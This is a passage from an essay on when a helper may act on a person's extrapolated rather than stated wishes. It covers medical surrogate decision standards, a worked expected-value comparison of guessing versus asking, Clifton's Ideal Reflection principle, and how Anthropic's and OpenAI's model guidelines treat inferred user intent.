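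The reply works for the bridge and the poisoned glass, where the person is missing a fact, would agree within seconds of learning it, and can complain afterwards if the helper was wrong. It works less well for Fred's hatred of Steve. Fred does wish to hate less, but in the moment he may insist that this hatred is different, and then the helper's only basis for overriding him is the extrapolation.

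The reply doesn't cover the farmer of 1800, who hears all about the America of 2000 and rejects it. One can still say that the law should stop him from keeping slaves, because of what slavery does to the people he enslaves. That reason would be just as good if no improved version of him ever agreed. Claiming that his real self wants abolition adds nothing to the case, and it is the sort of claim Berlin feared.

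Berlin's objection also applies to better helpers. Yudkowsky's two reasons for restraint would not apply to a machine that predicted people perfectly and had no urge to meddle. Such a machine could still wrong Fred by treating its correct prediction as his consent.

### Patients who cannot speak

Fred can at least protest. Doctors and courts have had to decide what to do for people who can't, and in the United States they commonly apply three standards in order, moving to the next when the evidence for the one before runs out:

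| Standard | What it asks | What kind of answer it is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior instructions | What did the patient say they wanted, for example in a living will? | A report |
| Substituted judgement | What would the patient choose now, if they could? | An extrapolation |
| Best interests | What would be best for the patient? | A judgement about the patient's good |

In substituted judgement, M is the patient as their family knew them, C adds the facts of the illness and restores the patient's ability to decide, and q is the choice of treatment. The best-interests standard can be applied without a model of the patient's wishes, although most people would want one.

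The order puts a report above an extrapolation, even though the report may be ten years old and the extrapolation takes account of what the doctors have learned since. One good reason is that relatives predict patients' wishes wrongly about a third of the time. Another is that following a living will the patient signed leaves the decision with the patient. But the boundary between report and extrapolation is less sharp than it looks in the table. Few living wills mention the exact situation that arises, so applying "no machines" to an unexpected case already involves some extrapolation.

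A Massachusetts case from 1977 shows how far courts have stretched substituted judgement. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had leukaemia, and had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life. He had never been able to form a view about chemotherapy. The state's highest court asked what he would choose if he were competent, but told the decision-maker to take his present and future incompetence into account. This closely resembles Railton's ideal advisor, who is fully informed but gives advice for the actual person's situation. But Saikewicz had left almost no evidence of what he would want on such a question. The court probably extrapolated what a reasonable person would want in his position, which is hard to distinguish from his best interests.

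In English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal binds doctors if it applies to the treatment in question. Otherwise they decide by the patient's best interests, and must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. So what the patient would have wanted is evidence about their best interests rather than a separate standard that outranks them.

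The hardest cases are those in which an old report conflicts with what the person wants now. The retired judge wrote that she wanted no treatment if she developed dementia, but now that she has it, she would accept the antibiotics. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), argued for respecting such instructions, because the earlier, competent person was able to judge what shape her whole life should have. Rebecca Dresser objected that the patient may no longer care about the shape of her life, and has present interests that deserve protection. Neither position depends on better extrapolation. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether a report keeps its authority after the person who made it has changed. This is Pettigrew's question about changing selves, in a case where the patient may die.

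### Guessing and asking

Often the person can speak, and the helper only has to decide whether to bother them by asking. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend on the sofa would like lemonade. Bringing it has a value of 5 if you are right and −2 if you are wrong, because she will feel obliged to drink it. The expected value of guessing is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3.

You could ask first, but we subtract 1 for interrupting her telephone call. If she says yes, you bring the lemonade, and if she says no, you bring nothing. The expected value of asking is 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, so guessing is better.

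Now suppose she might be allergic to something in it, and a wrong guess would have a value of −100. Guessing is then worth 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, while asking is still worth 3.5.

| Loss if wrong | Guess | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −5.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Asking becomes the better choice once the loss from a wrong guess exceeds 10. In general, asking is better when the chance of being wrong times the loss from a wrong guess is greater than the loss from asking. The gain of 5 doesn't affect this comparison, because when your guess is right, you get it whether or not you ask.

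If she is asleep and you can't ask, you have to compare guessing with doing nothing, and the choice now flips at a loss of 45. So for losses between 10 and 45, it is better to ask if you can and guess if you can't. But doing nothing can be worth less than zero. If she were unconscious and bleeding, and leaving her alone were worth −200, even a guess worth −5.5 would be much better. This is why surgeons operate on unconscious strangers without knowing what they want.

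These figures hold only if you know how accurate your guesses are, and the couples who predicted each other's opinions greatly overestimated their accuracy. If your real chance of being right is 0.68, the figure for relatives, you should start asking when the loss is only about 3. It also helps to ask a better question, such as "What would you like?" If she names something you can bring, you get the 5 in every case, so asking is worth 4 and becomes better than guessing when the loss reaches 5.

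Asking becomes less useful when a helper does it all the time. OpenAI (2025) warned in its guidance on model behaviour that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Suppose your friend has stopped listening and says yes to half the things she doesn't want. With a loss of 100, asking is now worth 4.5 − 5 − 1 = −1.5, so you would do better to bring nothing.

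Sometimes a helper can reduce the loss from a mistake instead. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model should offer to archive them so that the user can recover anything it misjudged. If archiving cuts the loss from 100 to 2, the model hardly needs to predict what the user would think of each email.

This arithmetic doesn't settle a real conflict between a report and an extrapolation. Asking about the lemonade helps because you don't yet have a report, but Fred has already said "box A". He will only give the same answer again unless you also explain something, and then the quality of the explanation matters more than the trouble of asking.

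### Deferring to an ideal version of yourself

So far one person has been deciding for another. You might think that deferring to an ideal self is less objectionable when it is your own and you are deciding for yourself. Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, proposes a principle of this kind, which he calls *Ideal Reflection*. The ideal agent has the same evidence as you but reasons vastly better, and considers far more hypotheses. Your expected values should match what you expect the ideal agent's expected values to be. Because people often can't put numbers on such things, he states it as a comparison:

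You should expect X to be better than Y if and only if your expectation of E\*[X] is greater than your expectation of E\*[Y].

Here E\*[X] is the value the ideal agent would expect X to have, which you don't know and have to estimate.

Suppose Fred has some clues about the boxes, such as their weights and something the seller said. He feels 70% sure that the $1,000 diamond is in A, so A is worth $700 to him and B is worth $300. But he knows he has hardly thought about the clues. He thinks there is a 40% chance that a perfect reasoner with the same clues would be 90% sure of A, and a 60% chance that it would be only 20% sure. He therefore expects its confidence in A to be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. By Ideal Reflection, he should value A at $480 and B at $520, and switch to B.

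This differs from asking what Fred would want if he knew more. The ideal reasoner hasn't looked in the boxes, and if the clues are worthless it has no more idea than Fred does. For the same reason, Clifton distinguishes his principle, Ideal Reflection, from the law of total expectation, a standard result in probability theory. Under that law, your present expectation equals the average of the expectations you would have after some future evidence. The law covers new evidence when the reasoning is already perfect, while Ideal Reflection covers better reasoning about the same evidence.

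The principle is plausible for beliefs. It would be odd for Fred to say that he expects a better reasoner to favour B but that he favours A. Clifton thinks that people who took the principle seriously might become far less certain about the effects of their actions, since they would have to allow for considerations they have never thought of.

Clifton's principle concerns beliefs and expected values, and it is harder to apply to wishes. When Fred defers about the diamond, there is a fact about where it is, and good reasoning tends to find it. If his ideal self wants different things from life, there may be no such fact, and then deferring means adopting somebody else's tastes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that your ideal self would rate a life full of cheesecake at 1,000 and a 20% chance that it would rate it at 0, while it would certainly rate your present life at 100. The expected rating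 of the cheesecake life is 800, so under a version of Ideal Reflection for wishes, you should choose it. That version doesn't account for Yudkowsky's distinction between instructions and warnings.

Clifton doubts whether "the ideal" is well defined even for beliefs. Somebody would have to specify it by a process of reflection, and he accepts Carlsmith's argument that probably no single process is privileged. If several ideal agents disagree about the boxes, Fred's expectations may have to become indeterminate too, and then the principle may not tell him which box to take.

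A reasonable compromise is to treat what you expect your ideal self to think as strong evidence about facts and weaker evidence about what to want. Even this needs care when a helper applies it to Fred, because the helper can only use their own estimate of what the ideal Fred thinks. Fred would then be deferring to the helper.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have to decide how their models should choose between stated and extrapolated wishes, since users constantly ask for things they haven't thought through. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It lists several things Claude should attend to in a request, including the immediate desire, the final goal behind it, and background preferences the user might not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. Claude should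 also respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and care about their long-term well-being.

Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want a new argument. If a user wants one bug fixed, Claude should point out any others it notices but needn't fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can say so but should then try to do it their way. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

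Anthropic uses the idea of endorsement on reflection more narrowly, to decide which kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, even on reflection, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer might not be. The extrapolation needed is small and often starts from something the user has said.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend and value, rather than to the literal wording of their instructions. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

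The new text, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, addresses extrapolation and makes Berlin's point clearly. OpenAI says that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can raise this and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

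Other examples show how a model may use a wish it has inferred. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model helping someone compare job offers can use priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. In another example, a user orders pad Thai, and the model has seen a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. It should ask whether to add a note, rather than ignore the allergy or disclose it to a new restaurant without asking. Asking takes a few seconds, and a wrong guess could be fatal. The right answer here is obvious, which supports thezvi's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

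OpenAI is stricter when a model acts for someone. In the 2025 version, a model could advise a user about a quarrel with a colleague but could never message the colleague on its own initiative. It also had to stay within the limits agreed with the user, even if exceeding them seemed best for the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports the same rule in the new version.

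The 2025 version also told models to assume that a user they know little about has goals like those of an average, reasonable person, unless there is evidence otherwise. With the same proviso, they should assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness, truth, self-actualisation and the general flourishing of humanity. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. These assumptions also idealise the user slightly, since many people would hope to value truth and kindness.

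A model that warns its user and then obeys looks rather like the genie that Yudkowsky condemned. Both companies reduce the resemblance by making their models refuse some requests whatever the user says. The models refuse mainly because of the harm a request would do, so they don't have to claim that the user secretly agrees with them. For less harmful requests, the companies treat their models more like Yudkowsky's human friend, who accepts Fred's final decision.

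It isn't always easy to tell which of a person's stated wishes should be final, because people also give instructions about their own future requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic, the model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they say yes. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all, presumably because that isn't the kind of order they were worried about. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the earlier rule a considerable nuisance to undo. The model would then refuse a cake the user was plainly asking for, but it would be following the user's own earlier instruction and wouldn't have to predict what a wiser user would want.
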